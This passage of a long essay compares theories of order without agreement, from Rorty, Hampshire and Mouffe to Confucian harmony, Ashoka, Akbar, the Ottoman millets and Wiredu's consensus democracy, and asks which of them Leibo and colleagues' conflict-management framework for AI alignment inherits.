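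| Share of tweets in trending topics | Antagonisation | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 32.7% | 21.1% |
| Left-leaning accounts | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Right-leaning accounts | 48.8% | 18.9% |

Each estimate has a margin of 2 to 5 percentage points. The figures for criticism should be read with more caution, because the model found only 44 per cent of the tweets that the researchers had labelled as criticism. The gap between left and right may be partly due to right-wing parties being in opposition for most of the period. Trending topics are also unusually heated. In the four months for which Pournaki and Olbrich had a random sample of German tweets, antagonisation made up 32.5 per cent of tweets on trending topics, compared with 18.2 per cent of the random sample.

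Critical tweets received on average 2.18 times as many retweets as tweets that were neither critical nor antagonising, and antagonising tweets received 1.62 times as many. The most active retweeters hardly ever shared antagonising tweets from the other political camp. They shared critical ones somewhat more often, but still rarely. This fits an idea from Laclau and Mouffe's 1985 book, that a shared opponent can unite groups with little else in common. The right most often targeted the Green party, and the left most often targeted the far-right AfD.

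Pournaki and Olbrich say they have not measured Mouffe's concepts directly. For Mouffe, antagonism is a permanent possibility in human relations, and it can exist where nobody has written anything hostile. Their category of "criticism" covers only part of her agonism, because adversaries may be angry and passionate as long as they accept each other's right to take part. The coding rule counts calling someone a clown as antagonisation, although a person can call a minister a clown and still accept the election that put her in office. The figure of 32.7 per cent therefore probably includes a good deal of speech that is rude but still agonistic. Pournaki and Olbrich also accept that people may be right to deny legitimacy to an actor who is trying to undermine democracy, but their coding rule does not separate such cases from the rest.

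## Can a liberal order do without philosophical foundations?

Mouffe doubted that proofs make people loyal to democracy. The American philosopher Richard Rorty (1931–2007) thought that no philosophical proof of democracy's worth exists. He was an anti-foundationalist, meaning he believed that political institutions don't need such a proof to be worth defending. He was also a pragmatist who treated ideas as tools and judged them by what they help people do, and he saw no conflict between this and his committed liberalism.

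### Democracy before philosophy

Rorty's 1988 essay *The Priority of Democracy to Philosophy* begins with Thomas Jefferson's remark that it did him no injury if his neighbour believed in twenty gods or none. Jefferson could leave religion out of politics because he assumed that believers and atheists share a moral faculty. Rorty drops that assumption. He thinks a democracy needs no agreement on theories of reason and human nature, just as Jefferson thought it needed none on theology. In Rorty's view, a philosopher may still devise a theory of the self that suits democratic institutions, but the theory does not justify those institutions.

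Rorty was only partly right to believe that Rawls had reached the same position by applying toleration to philosophy itself. Rawls lets each citizen believe that her own religion or philosophy supplies true foundations for the shared principles, whereas Rorty thinks nobody has such foundations. A Catholic who believes in natural law can therefore accept Rawls's theory as it stands. She has to reject Rorty's philosophy, though she can still be a good citizen of the democracy he describes.

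### Contingency, cruelty and the wider "we"

Rorty is sceptical about foundations. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), he argues that the words people use to judge their lives, such as "rights", "honour" or "sin", are products of history that could have turned out otherwise, and that nobody can step outside every vocabulary to check which one matches moral reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001) illustrates his view by comparing vocabularies to tools. A hammer may be better than a saw for a given job, but neither is better in general.

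Rorty calls a person who accepts this about her own deepest commitments an ironist. She doubts the vocabulary she grew up with, and tries to ease the doubt by getting to know other people and other books. She can also be a liberal. Rorty follows the political theorist Judith Shklar in defining a liberal as someone who believes that "cruelty is the worst thing we do", and he offers no neutral argument for that belief. He separates public justice from private self-creation, and calls their demands "equally valid, yet forever incommensurable". For example, a reader may use Nietzsche to remake her own life without treating him as a guide to social policy.

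For Rorty, moral progress means coming to see more, and more varied, people as "one of us". His 1993 lecture *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality* opens with reports of atrocities against Muslims in Bosnia. Rorty concludes that the Serb killers did not see themselves as violating human rights, because they did not regard their victims as fellow human beings. Someone who thinks this way can agree that all humans have rights and still go on killing. Rorty therefore puts his hope in sad and moving stories that help people imagine a stranger's suffering, as Harriet Beecher Stowe's novels helped readers imagine the suffering of American slaves.

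In *Democracy and philosophy*, a lecture he gave in Tehran, Rorty suggests that racial equality and votes for women would have bewildered Jefferson and Immanuel Kant, since neither had deduced them from his own principles. He takes this to show that moral insight comes from imagining a better future and trying to build it, not from deduction of the kind used in mathematics. But the women who met at Seneca Falls in 1848 to demand the vote rewrote Jefferson's Declaration of Independence to include women. They used his principle to reach a conclusion he had missed, and their argument would have been harder to make without it.

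Stories have two further weaknesses. They can narrow the "we", as when Serbian nationalists used accounts of Serb suffering to stir up hatred of Muslims. And Rorty himself says that sympathy shrinks under hardship. Sharing food with poor strangers is natural in normal times, but in a famine it may seem disloyal to one's family, so sympathy is least reliable when strangers most need protection. *Suffering, Sympathy, and Security* (2009) concludes that Rorty's "sentimental education" is not an adequate answer to present human rights problems, and considers combining his emphasis on sentiment with an analysis of responsibility. That seems right, and Rorty can accept it, since he supported human rights institutions and objected only to the claim that philosophy had grounded them.

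### The debt to Dewey

Rorty named the American pragmatist John Dewey as the source of many of his main ideas. Dewey treated thinking as a way of coping with an environment, continuous with what simpler animals do, and he wanted philosophy to serve democratic reform. In the autobiographical essay *Trotsky and the Wild Orchids* (1992), Rorty says that because of views he shares with Dewey and Nietzsche, he cannot tell students that their society embodies "Truth and Reason", though he is willing to tell them that it is one of the better societies so far invented.

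Many Dewey scholars think Rorty left out too much of Dewey's thought. One of them, Thelma Lavine, considers scientific method Dewey's central concept, and Rorty saw little value in it. The omission matters for politics. Hilary Putnam found in Dewey an argument that democracy is worth having because free discussion helps a society notice and correct its mistakes. That argument rests on experience rather than eternal truths, so a pragmatist who accepts it can defend democracy as more than a personal preference.

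The quilt image that Leibo and colleagues borrow comes from Rorty's *Pragmatism as Anti-Authoritarianism* (2021), which The New Republic describes as an edited transcript of ten lectures he gave in Girona in 1996. Rorty compares moral progress to sewing a huge "polychrome quilt", and contrasts this with hoping to see some deep truth more clearly. In his essay "Ethics Without Principles", which uses the same image, he explains that pragmatists try to reduce one difference at a time, for example between Christians and Muslims in a particular Bosnian village, by pointing to many small things the two groups have in common.

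### Hampshire and the other side of the case

The Oxford philosopher Stuart Hampshire also expected moral conflict to last, but he thought fair politics could rest on something more widespread than liberal habits. In *Justice Is Conflict*, the lectures behind his 1999 book, Hampshire (1996) separates justice in substance from justice in procedure. Justice in substance concerns who should own what, or how severely a court should punish a crime, and people will always disagree about it because they have different ideas of a good life. Justice in procedure has one universal requirement, that those who decide should hear the other side.

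Hampshire argues that almost every organised society needs somebody to judge between rival claims, a council to weigh policies such as war and peace, and some form of inquiry after a disaster. The rules differ from place to place, but all three institutions have to consider opposing arguments. A decision made without hearing one side is therefore unjust everywhere, whatever one's idea of the good. Even duelling had a kind of fairness that an ambush lacks, because its rules gave both men an equal chance.

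Hampshire extends the point to individual minds. Plato modelled the just city on a soul in which reason rules and the parts live in harmony. Hampshire reverses this, suggesting that people learn to think by copying public argument. A child hears adults contradict each other and later has similar exchanges in her own head. He concludes that everyone already weighs pros and cons in pursuing their own aims. He calls this "a kind of transcendental argument", meaning an argument from something nobody can avoid doing to what they accept by doing it.

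The argument has a gap, because weighing considerations does not commit someone to hearing the people affected. A review of Hampshire in The New York Review of Books notes that even dictators must listen to generals and admirals. But a dictator listens to his generals because he wants to win, and he can consider every reason for sparing a group of rebels without letting any rebel speak. *'Audi Alteram Partem' but Why?*, whose title begins with the Latin for "hear the other side", addresses how to justify fair hearing as a basis for settling conflicts of value.

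Hampshire conceded part of the point in an interview with Sheehy, *Sir Stuart Hampshire*. When Sheehy asked about people who prefer force, Hampshire replied that no argument can reach a group that says "either you accept this or we shall kill you". He also recalled that Soviet diplomats at the end of the Second World War fought hard over every point of procedure, although Stalin cared nothing for the United Nations when it came to a showdown. Hampshire saw this as evidence of how deeply people love a contest with rules, but it is equally good evidence that the love of rules may not restrain anyone when the stakes are high.

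Hampshire's more modest claim still holds. Opponents who share no moral principles may still share a court or a parliament, and they can respect its procedures while detesting the result. Hampshire, a socialist, said he would usually accept defeat by conservatives and expect the same from them, except where a policy was overwhelmingly evil. He valued this respect for fair process for its own sake, and so considered it more than a modus vivendi.

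Hampshire and Rorty agree that no philosophical system will reconcile people's ideals. But Hampshire believes in a constant human nature, with a shared practice of argument and shared evils such as starvation and torture. Rorty accepts that people everywhere feel pain, but denies that this fact alone gives anyone a reason to care about a stranger. According to *Rorty and Human Rights*, he thinks there are no morally relevant "transcultural facts".

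Hampshire and Rorty also expect different things from the imagination. Hampshire thinks stories, rituals and memories mostly divide people into groups with their own loyalties, while two-sided argument crosses the boundaries between groups. His example is the slogan "Remember 1689" on a wall in Belfast, where an appeal to be reasonable and forget the past would sound like a demand to give up one's identity. Rorty relies on stories to cross the boundaries that Hampshire thinks they maintain. Both can be right, depending on the story. Hampshire's procedures have an advantage, though, because they can protect people whose stories have failed to move anyone.

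### Relativism and the convinced fascist

Rorty called himself an ethnocentrist, by which he meant that people can only begin from the standards of the culture that formed them. He was not a relativist, though many critics took him for one. Relativism is the view that what is right in one society may be wrong in another and that neither is mistaken. Rorty thought slavery was wrong wherever it existed, and he judged it by his own standards because he had no others.

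The worry then returns as a question about how two cultures can settle a conflict rationally if each has only its own standards. Rorty distinguished two meanings of "rational". The first requires criteria that every party must accept, which may not exist. The second requires open-minded discussion and a willingness to compare alternatives, which people can often manage, and Rorty recommended keeping only this meaning. Cheryl Misak, another pragmatist, objects that without objectivity Rorty loses the ability to criticise anything. Voparil (2026) reads him more sympathetically, as holding that people are responsible for their own norms and answer for them to one another.

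Misak's objection is too strong, because a person can criticise a practice without claiming that her standards are grounded in the nature of the universe. But Rorty does give up one kind of criticism. A society might come to approve of cruelty through discussion that all its members considered open and thorough. Rorty could call this a change for the worse by his current standards. A moral realist could add that the society had made a mistake that none of its members could see, and many people think this further claim is true.

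Rorty thought it pointless to try to prove a convinced fascist irrational, since the fascist can reject every liberal premise and remain consistent. In a 1990 reply to the philosopher Thomas McCarthy, he said that he would have no idea how to refute a Nazi but some idea how to convert one. He would describe how pleasant life can be in a free society and how horrible the camps were, and try to make the Führer look like an ignorant paranoiac, though he admitted that this might not work.

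A foundationalist's proof that all persons have equal dignity will not persuade someone who rejects its premises, so as a means of persuasion it is no better than Rorty's descriptions, which some critics find feeble. It might still give liberals themselves confidence when resistance is dangerous. Rorty believed that people can stand by commitments they know to be contingent. Some clearly can, though this is a psychological question that his philosophy does not settle.

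### Does Rorty shield liberal society from criticism?

Richard Bernstein, a fellow pragmatist and friend of Rorty's, argued in 1987 that Rorty's talk of "we" liberals hides disagreement among liberals about what liberalism means. He thought Rorty ended up defending the status quo. The following year the feminist philosopher Nancy Fraser criticised Rorty's split between public and private. If radical theory belongs to private self-creation, she argued, public life is left with small reforms in a vocabulary everyone already shares. The "we" who share it may include employers and workers, or husbands and wives, whose interests conflict. Feminists had also shown that supposedly private matters such as housework are political.

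Rorty answered Bernstein that they wanted mostly the same social-democratic reforms and disagreed mainly about how much philosophy could help. He moved further towards Fraser. In "Feminism and Pragmatism" he praised the feminists Catharine MacKinnon and Marilyn Frye as prophets whose new language let people see injustices that the old language had concealed. In *Achieving Our Country* (1998) he criticised the academic left for neglecting economic inequality. His Tehran lecture, also published as *Democracy and Philosophy*, reports left-wing Democrats' complaint that the United States is a constitutional democracy but not yet an egalitarian one.

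These replies refute the charge that Rorty was indifferent to injustice at home. Kremer, in *Rorty on Science and Politics*, also rejects the charge of complacency. Other critics remain unconvinced, and *Richard Rorty in Retrospect* accuses him of dismissing American misdeeds in Guatemala and Iran as a normal part of foreign policy.

Part of Fraser's criticism still holds, because Rorty distrusted theories that claim to uncover hidden, systematic causes of injustice. A novel can make readers pity a worker who loses a hand in a factory, but it may take an economist to show that such injuries will continue because the law makes them cheap for the owner. Anti-foundationalism gives no reason to reject that kind of theory, and a pragmatist should use it if it helps.

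### Winning people over or living alongside them

Rorty openly wanted liberal societies to win people over. He hoped to make liberalism the most attractive choice by comparing the lives that different practices lead to. He wanted writers to bring overlooked people into view so that, once admitted as citizens, they would be treated "just like all the rest of us". His quilt is an image of progress in which strangers come to feel that they belong together. Public Seminar's *Richard Rorty in Barcelona* quotes a passage from the book that contains the quilt, which describes a duty to seek "unforced agreement with other human beings" on the beliefs that help people to cooperate.

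Leibo and colleagues use the quilt for a different purpose. Their stitches are the conventions, norms and institutions that connect communities which may never come to resemble or even like each other. Suppose a religious community takes its girls out of school at twelve. Rorty would want a journalist to tell one girl's story, in the hope that readers and eventually her parents would change their minds. He would consider it progress if the practice ended. By the standard of coexistence, the arrangement succeeds if the community and its neighbours keep the peace, even if the practice never ends.

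The appropriateness framework lets such a community shape the AI systems it uses, within limits set by the wider society. If a girl asks her family's assistant about secondary schools, Rorty would want her to get a full answer. The framework gives her one only if the wider society's limits require it. Her protection then comes from a judgement about what children are owed, which coexistence alone does not supply.

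Rorty's position and that of Leibo and colleagues partly overlap. In a reply to the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, Rorty compared a decent world order to a bazaar surrounded by private clubs. In the bazaar, people who loathe each other's beliefs still haggle peacefully. He could accept coexistence as a start and hope for more. Leibo and colleagues also say they want collective flourishing as well as peace, but they have dropped the part of Rorty's view from which he judged what direction progress should take. Rorty's candour about wanting to convert others has a drawback too, because a community that fears assimilation has good reason to distrust somebody who hopes to convert it.

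### When facts become local

Rorty applied his view to knowledge in general as well as politics, and Leibo and colleagues follow him. They hold that the standards of evidence behind any factual claim, which they call epistemic norms, are local. One community may trust repeatable tests, while another trusts sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. Yet Leibo and colleagues also call this core assumption "empirically justified" and cite research on inherited techniques.

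In one of the studies they cite, by Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019), a series of volunteers adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. The wheels got faster from one volunteer to the next, but the volunteers' understanding of the physics did not improve. This is good evidence that a culture can improve a technique without understanding it. But the experimenters could show this only by measuring the wheel's speed, which did not depend on anyone's norms. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that facts depend on local norms, as table manners do.

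Leibo and colleagues could reply, as Rorty might, that "empirically justified" means justified by the standards of scientists, who are their main readers. That reply is consistent, but it gives a community that trusts scripture over experiments no reason to accept their framework. It also weakens their answer to the charge of relativism. They say that communities may differ but the social mechanisms that keep the peace between them must work, and that researchers can study rigorously which ones do. Whether a mechanism works is a question of fact, but the answer is of little use if each community judges it by its own standard.

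Shared resources raise the same problem in practice. If two villages use one well, and a laboratory finds dangerous bacteria that the elders of one village deny, the villages cannot each act on their own view of the water, because someone has to decide whether to close the well. Rorty could recommend the laboratory's standard because it predicts illness better, and he never denied that the world acts on people whatever they believe. Leibo and colleagues could say the same, but they would then have to admit that, for some purposes, one community's standards of evidence are better than another's.

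## How have non-Western traditions conceived order without uniformity?

The theories discussed so far come from Europe and North America, and most assume citizens who vote. Older political orders elsewhere also had to hold together people with lasting differences, usually under an unelected ruler. Some of their ideas are still in use, and a few have reached AI ethics.

### Harmony and sameness in China

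The Zuo Tradition, a Chinese chronicle from roughly the fourth century BCE, tells of a duke who says that only one of his courtiers, Ju, is in harmony with him. His minister Yan Ying answers that Ju merely agrees with the duke and repeats his opinions back to him. "Harmony is like a stew", Yan Ying explains, in the translation given in Frog in Well's *Mixing water with water* (2013). A cook combines fish or meat with water, salt and sour plum, adds what is lacking and tones down what is too strong. Nobody would want to eat water seasoned with more water. Similarly, a good minister points out what is wrong with a plan the ruler likes and what is right in a plan he rejects, so the ruler decides better.

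Chenyang Li's *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism* (2008) traces the idea further back, to Shi Bo, a minister of the eighth century BCE who praised the early kings for blending the five flavours. Confucius used the same contrast to describe character in *Analects* 13.23, where he says that a gentleman harmonises without being the same as others, while a petty person does the reverse.

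Li reads harmony as a continuing process rather than conformity to a pattern fixed in advance. Different things act on one another, often with some tension, and each changes. This requires more of people than Gray's modus vivendi, whose parties can stay as they are so long as they keep the peace. *Soup, harmony, and disagreement* describes ways harmony and the freedom to think differently can support each other, while accepting that they may always come into conflict.

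In Yan Ying's comparison with cooking, the cook chooses the recipe, and a gentleman eats the stew, which calms his heart. Likewise, the minister may contradict the duke, but the duke decides. Yan Ying adds that under such a government the people have no wish to contend, so he wants argument at court partly to reduce it outside. Unequal roles, each with its duties, hold this order together, and the ruler and inherited ritual set the terms. Like Mouffe's adversary, Yan Ying's minister has a recognised place from which to object. But he can't campaign to replace the duke, and the two do not agree on principles as equals, so neither agonism nor overlapping consensus describes the arrangement well.

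Critics of harmony can point to China in the 2000s, when the leader Hu Jintao made a "harmonious society" an official goal and internet users began to say that posts the censors had deleted had "been harmonised". Confucius's saying is still quoted in public. China Daily's *Confucius quote* (2022) translates it as "A gentleman seeks harmony, not conformity" and was part of a series celebrating an international forum in Qufu.

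By Yan Ying's standard, a government that deletes criticism is seasoning water with water. The censors have therefore misused his idea, and a Chinese critic can tell them so by citing a text they claim to honour. But citing it would not protect her if they refused to listen. Yan Ying could speak because the duke let him, and he describes no institution that would have protected him from a duke who preferred Ju.

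### Ashoka and Akbar

Ashoka, who ruled most of the Indian subcontinent in the third century BCE, became a Buddhist and had his policies carved on rocks and pillars across his empire. In the twelfth major rock edict, he says that he honours every sect, but cares less about gifts and honours than about growth in what is essential to each. He says this growth begins with restraint in speech. People should not praise their own sect or disparage another without good occasion, and even then only mildly. Anyone who runs down other sects out of devotion to his own does his own sect the greater harm. Ashoka also wants people to listen to one another's teachings.

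Ashoka does not forbid criticism, and he hopes for more than peaceful coexistence because he expects the sects to improve through contact with one another. For this reason, the political theorist Rajeev Bhargava reads the edicts as calling for a civility that goes beyond toleration. *Soup, harmony, and disagreement* notes the resemblance between Ashoka's project and Confucian harmony.

The inscriptions record what Ashoka wanted, which is poor evidence of how his subjects behaved. They also show that he had his own view of what was essential. His first rock edict prohibits animal sacrifice, a central part of Brahmin ritual. Although he asked the sects to be gentle with one another, in another inscription he orders the expulsion of monks or nuns who split the Buddhist community, to which he himself belonged. They must put on white robes, the dress of laypeople, and live elsewhere.

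The Mughal emperor Akbar, a Muslim who ruled mostly Hindu subjects from 1556 to 1605, called his policy *sulh-i kul*, or peace with all. He abolished a tax on Hindu pilgrims and then the *jizya*, a tax that Muslim rulers levied on non-Muslims. From 1575 he held religious debates at his capital, at first among Muslims and later with Hindus, Jains, Zoroastrians and Jesuits. In *The Argumentative Indian* (2005), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen presents Akbar and the ancient Indian emperor Ashoka as early champions of public discussion, and credits Akbar with the view that the state should favour no religion.

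That is a fair account of Akbar's aims, but the policy also increased his power. In 1579 he obtained a declaration from leading Muslim scholars that allowed him to choose between their opinions when they disagreed. Because the peace depended on the ruler, a successor could end it. Akbar's great-grandson Aurangzeb brought back the *jizya* in 1679.

Like Gray, Ashoka and Akbar did not ask the sects to agree on doctrine. But Gray has in mind terms that the parties negotiate themselves, while the two emperors announced theirs. Akbar is closer to Hobbes, because his peace depended on a sovereign strong enough to make every religious party keep it. Ashoka relied more on persuasion, though he also appointed officials to spread his message.

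### The Ottoman millets

The Ottoman sultans left much more to the communities. After Mehmed II captured Constantinople in 1453, he installed a new patriarch over the Orthodox Christians. Orthodox, Armenian and Jewish leaders ran their own schools, as well as courts that handled matters such as marriage, divorce and inheritance. These communities later became known as millets. The historian Benjamin Braude argued in 1982 that a uniform system dating from Mehmed's reign is largely a myth. Arrangements varied from town to town for centuries, and the uniform system dates mostly from the nineteenth century.

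Self-rule let the communities worship, teach their children and settle family disputes under their own law at a time when many European rulers were expelling religious minorities. But non-Muslims had a lower status than Muslims. They paid the *jizya*, needed permission to build or repair churches and synagogues, and could not normally testify against a Muslim in an Islamic court.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), calls the Ottoman millet system "a federation of theocracies". He contrasts the Ottomans' toleration of groups, which could live by their own religious laws, with liberal toleration, which also protects individuals who question their group's beliefs, change them or leave. Members of a millet had little of this individual protection. In 1843 the Ottoman authorities executed an Armenian who had converted to Islam and then returned to Christianity.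 Three years later the Armenian patriarch excommunicated Armenians who had become Protestants, which cut them off from the community that registered their marriages and buried their dead. Under British pressure, the government recognised the Protestants as a separate community, which put them under a different religious authority.

Christians and Jews could get around their community leaders by taking many family and property cases to an Islamic court, and they often did so when its rules suited them better. A widow who expected a larger inheritance there could use that option to bargain, and the overlap between courts helped her more than her community's self-rule did.

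Kymlicka uses the millets to criticize Rawls. If toleration meant only that different faiths live in peace, the millets would have achieved it without liberal rights. Kymlicka thinks liberals must value autonomy to explain why individuals should also be free to abandon their faith, but Rawls wanted to keep autonomy out of the public argument. Rawls can answer that his view of citizens as free to change their religion applies only to politics. But a community that punishes apostasy denies its members even this political freedom, so Kymlicka seems right that the answer will not satisfy it. States that still leave family law to religious authorities face a similar problem.

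Of these orders, the millets come closest to a modus vivendi, and Gray counts the Ottoman Empire as a legitimate regime. The sultan gained taxes and peace, and religious leaders gained state backing for their authority. But the sultan set the terms, and the communities could not enforce them against him. In 1915 the Ottoman government began destroying its Armenian population.

### Wiredu and decision by consensus

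The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu looked to an African past for an alternative to majority rule. Newly independent African states had copied multi-party elections from Europe. Where voters divide along ethnic lines, the same groups may lose every election. In *Democracy by Consensus*, Wiredu recalls a Ghanaian ruling party whose slogan was "We are many and they are few".

In *Demokratie und Konsens in traditioneller afrikanischer Philosophie*, a German translation of a 1995 essay, Wiredu (1998) takes as his model the Ashanti kingdom in what is now Ghana, whose people belong to the larger Akan group. In each town, people descended from the same woman formed a lineage, and each lineage agreed on a head. The heads sat on the town council under a chief from the royal lineage. The queen mother chose the chief, but her choice needed the approval of the council and the townspeople. Town councils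 sent representatives to district councils, which sent representatives to a national council under the king. At every level, members talked until they agreed and never held a formal vote. The chief's official word was the decision of his council, and a chief who kept overriding it was likely to lose his position.

Wiredu distinguishes formal from substantive representation. A minority with seats on a council has formal representation, but it has substantive representation only if its will also counts in the decision. Majority rule can deny a minority substantive representation indefinitely. Wiredu says the Ashanti regarded substantive representation as a basic human right.

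Wiredu means consensus about what to do, which does not require people to share beliefs. When a council must choose between options that allow no compromise, such as war and peace, members who still have doubts voluntarily suspend them so that the council can act. They do not pretend to have changed their minds. Wiredu thinks it would make no sense to ask them to change a belief, because people should do that only for reasons. On questions that allow compromise, each side gives up part of what it wants, and the result may be something that nobody considers the right answer but that is "acknowledged by all to be what is to be done in the circumstances". Wiredu thinks people will do this only if no group always has to give way.

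He also admits that consensus requires a shared commitment to basic morality. A slave and a hardened slave master, for example, cannot compromise about human freedom. The example is awkward for his model because the precolonial Ashanti kept slaves, who had no lineage of their own to represent them in council.

The Nigerian philosopher Emmanuel Chukwudi Eze doubted that argument alone had made the councils work. Wiredu says that a chief influenced his council through the quality of his ideas, but also that the office was sacred because it linked the living with their ancestors. Eze (1998), in *Demokratie oder Konsensus?*, questions whether the ancestors played so small a part. Perhaps people reasoned together patiently because they already believed in a common origin and a common future. If so, secular states with many religions cannot simply revive the councils, and would need some new shared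 story in place of those beliefs. *Rationality and Consensus in Kwasi Wiredu's Traditional African Polities* goes further and concludes that, if Eze is right, consensus cannot work in a largely urban modern Africa. Oladipo, in *Tradition and the Quest for Democracy in Africa*, agrees that descent from a founding ancestor can no longer justify a government. He would instead base government on a constitution that every group helps to write and that gives regions considerable autonomy.

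Eze's other main target is an Ashanti image of a crocodile with two heads and one stomach. The heads fight over food, although it all goes to the same stomach. Wiredu takes the image to express the Ashanti belief that everyone's interests are ultimately the same and that discussion can reveal this. Eze replies that each head may enjoy the chewing. In his view, the interests of an oil company that wants to pump quickly in Nigeria and the Ogoni people who have to live beside the wells really do conflict. He adds that those who profit from an arrangement have good reason to persuade everyone else that "we" all want the same thing.

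Eze is right about the crocodile, but Wiredu's proposal can survive without it. People can compromise whenever each of them prefers a deal to deadlock, even if their interests differ fundamentally. *Democracy by Consensus* rests mainly on this more modest idea. The drawback is that if everyone must agree before anything changes, whoever benefits from the status quo can wait. The oil company, for example, can live with deadlock much longer than the Ogoni can. *A Response to Eze's critique of Wiredu's consensual democracy* argues that the model still has more appeal than Eze allows.

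The history is uncertain too. Ani (2021), in *The Challenge of Working with Believable Instead of Historically Verifiable Claims*, finds a tension between Wiredu's claims that the Ashanti deliberately rejected majority decisions and that they had no old word for voting, since they must have known about voting to reject it. Ani also points out that Wiredu drew his account of Ashanti government from a book by Kofi Busia that never mentions consensus. But Oladipo and Wiredu both cite a passage from a later book in which Busia says that councillors aimed at unanimity and "talked until this was achieved". However, Busia was a politician as well as a scholar, and he was arguing for democracy in Africa in that later book. Records of actual meetings would be better evidence, and *People and power in an African consensual democracy* (2021) draws on archival records of Akan deliberations as well as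 proverbs.

Wiredu's order needs less agreement than Rawls's, because citizens can act together without sharing a conception of justice, but more than a modus vivendi, because the parties aim at reconciliation and must want to restore good will. The elders of the lineages set the terms, with some check from below. Mouffe would object most that people who still disagree after a decision have no party to join. Soyemi, in *Deliberation, Dependence, and Freedom*, explains that majorities and minorities exist only while people are deliberating and disappear once they decide. Eze's view of democracy is nearer to Mouffe's, since he thinks its one essential agreement is to follow rules that give dissent as secure a place as assent. Ani looked for a middle way in an earlier article, *On traditional African consensual rationality*, which recommends "agonistic inquiry" as a protection against conformity.

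### Harmony and ubuntu in AI

Most of the AI work that draws on these traditions has changed how people describe AI more than how they build it. China's national committee on AI governance put "harmony and friendliness" first among the eight principles it issued in 2019, but a developer could satisfy that principle in almost any way. Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) applies ubuntu, a southern African ethic often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Mhlambi argues that AI developers have inherited a Western picture of the person as a solitary reasoner, and that this helps explain why their systems harm people whom that picture left out. This is a serious criticism of how companies collect data and whom they consult, but it isn't a guide to how an assistant should answer two users who disagree.

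Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and colleagues came closer to a design in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (2020). Drawing on Confucian ethics, they argue that a robot should rebuke a person who asks it to do something wrong, even if doing so is impolite, because this helps people to improve themselves. Such a robot would have something of Yan Ying's role, and it would raise the same question of who decides what deserves a rebuke.

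Chinese law has had a more direct effect on design. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that generative AI and recommendation systems in China must align with the "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party, and contrasts this central control with proposals to let different communities steer their own systems. Harmony is one of the twelve official values, but when one authority chooses the values for every system, the result is closer to what Yan Ying called sameness.

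Wiredu was not writing about AI, but his work suggests a more useful change. Averaging many raters' judgements gives each group formal representation, because every rating enters the total, but a group that is always outnumbered may never affect an answer. Substantive representation would require developers to record which groups lost each disagreement, check whether the same ones kept losing, and give their objections more weight if they did.

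## Which of these theories does the conflict-management view inherit?

Leibo and colleagues, who proposed the appropriateness framework, are mostly AI researchers and did not set out to continue any one school of political theory. In the abstract of their 2025 paper, they say the framework rests on conflict theory, cultural evolution, multi-agent systems and institutional economics. They don't list political philosophy, though they cite a good deal of it. Their citations show which books they had in mind, but a theory can also resemble one it never cites, so the arguments need comparing as well.

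### What the papers cite

Rorty is the main philosophical source. The 2025 paper takes its title from his image of a quilt and lists three of his books. Leibo and colleagues take the distinction between thick and thin morality from Walzer. They cite Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* for the related point that a culture's practices lose much of their meaning when reduced to universal principles. The paper also cites Hampshire's *Justice Is Conflict*, Mouffe's 1999 essay and the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom to support the claim that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold a divided society together.

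The only work by Rawls on the reference list is *A Theory of Justice*, which the paper cites for reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit. The paper treats this method as one way of correcting flawed judgements to reach a more "correct" set of values, which puts Rawls among the people who expect convergence. This is a little unfair even to the early Rawls, who left open whether different people would reach the same equilibrium. It also leaves out *Political Liberalism*, which starts from lasting disagreement. Berlin and Gray do not appear at all, although the paper calls its own position "pragmatism in the face of value pluralism".

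The longer 2024 paper has far more references but cites fewer political philosophers. Leibo and colleagues cite Mouffe's essay again, two of Rorty's books, and Walzer's *On Toleration* and *Thick and Thin*. They do not cite Rawls, Berlin, Gray, Hampshire or Williams. They do cite a 2020 paper by Iason Gabriel, who has proposed overlapping consensus as a basis for alignment, but they cite it for a different point.

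It also includes several books on convention, among them David Lewis's *Convention*, Robert Sugden's *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* and Peter Vanderschraaf's *Strategic Justice*. These develop Hume's idea that a convention can last because each person gains by keeping it as long as others do. Gray also claims Hume as an ancestor, so his theory and the AI proposal may share a source.

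### The theories side by side

The table simplifies every theory in it, and Berlin most of all, since he never worked out an account of why people obey.

| Theory | What disagreement is | Why people comply | What counts as success | Who sets the minimum terms | Should the order change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-management view | A lasting effect of different values, interests and social positions | Legitimacy, coercion, self-interest or inertia | Conflict stays peaceful and society flourishes | Lawmakers, regulators and the base model's provider | Yes, as norms change, in no fixed direction |
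| Berlin | A clash between genuine goods | No full account, though understanding others encourages toleration | People keep room to choose and avoid the worst cruelties | No single authority; the terms rest on long and wide human acceptance | Piecemeal, never towards a final harmony |
| Rawls | The normal result of free thought | The principles fit their own moral outlooks | Stability for the right reasons | Citizens, through principles that all could accept as equals | Yes, until it is just |
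| Gray | A clash between ways of life | Peace serves them | Different ways of life coexist | Human needs fix the universal evils, and the parties negotiate the rest | When the parties reopen the bargain |
| Mouffe | A permanent part of politics, bound up with power | Loyalty to liberty and equality, learned in practice | Opponents fight as adversaries, not enemies | A political decision about who counts as an adversary | Yes, to end subordination |
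| Rorty | A clash between vocabularies that history produced | Attachment to institutions they prefer to the known alternatives | Less cruelty and a wider "we" | Liberal societies, by their own standards | Yes, to include more people |
| Hampshire | A clash between ideas of the good, within people as well as between them | Respect for fair procedure | Every side gets a hearing | Nearly every society, through the rule of hearing the other side | When a fair procedure so decides |

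### A modus vivendi with Rorty's reasons

Gray's theory is the closest match in what it requires of people. Like Gray, Leibo and colleagues want common institutions without common values, care little why people keep the terms, and expect the terms to vary from place to place. Polycentric governance also somewhat resembles the overlapping authorities of Gray's medieval Europe. A reader of the forum version asked whether Leibo and colleagues were, in effect, looking for "a pragmatic solution for keeping conflict low" in a world of powerful and varied AI systems, which is a fair short description of a modus vivendi.

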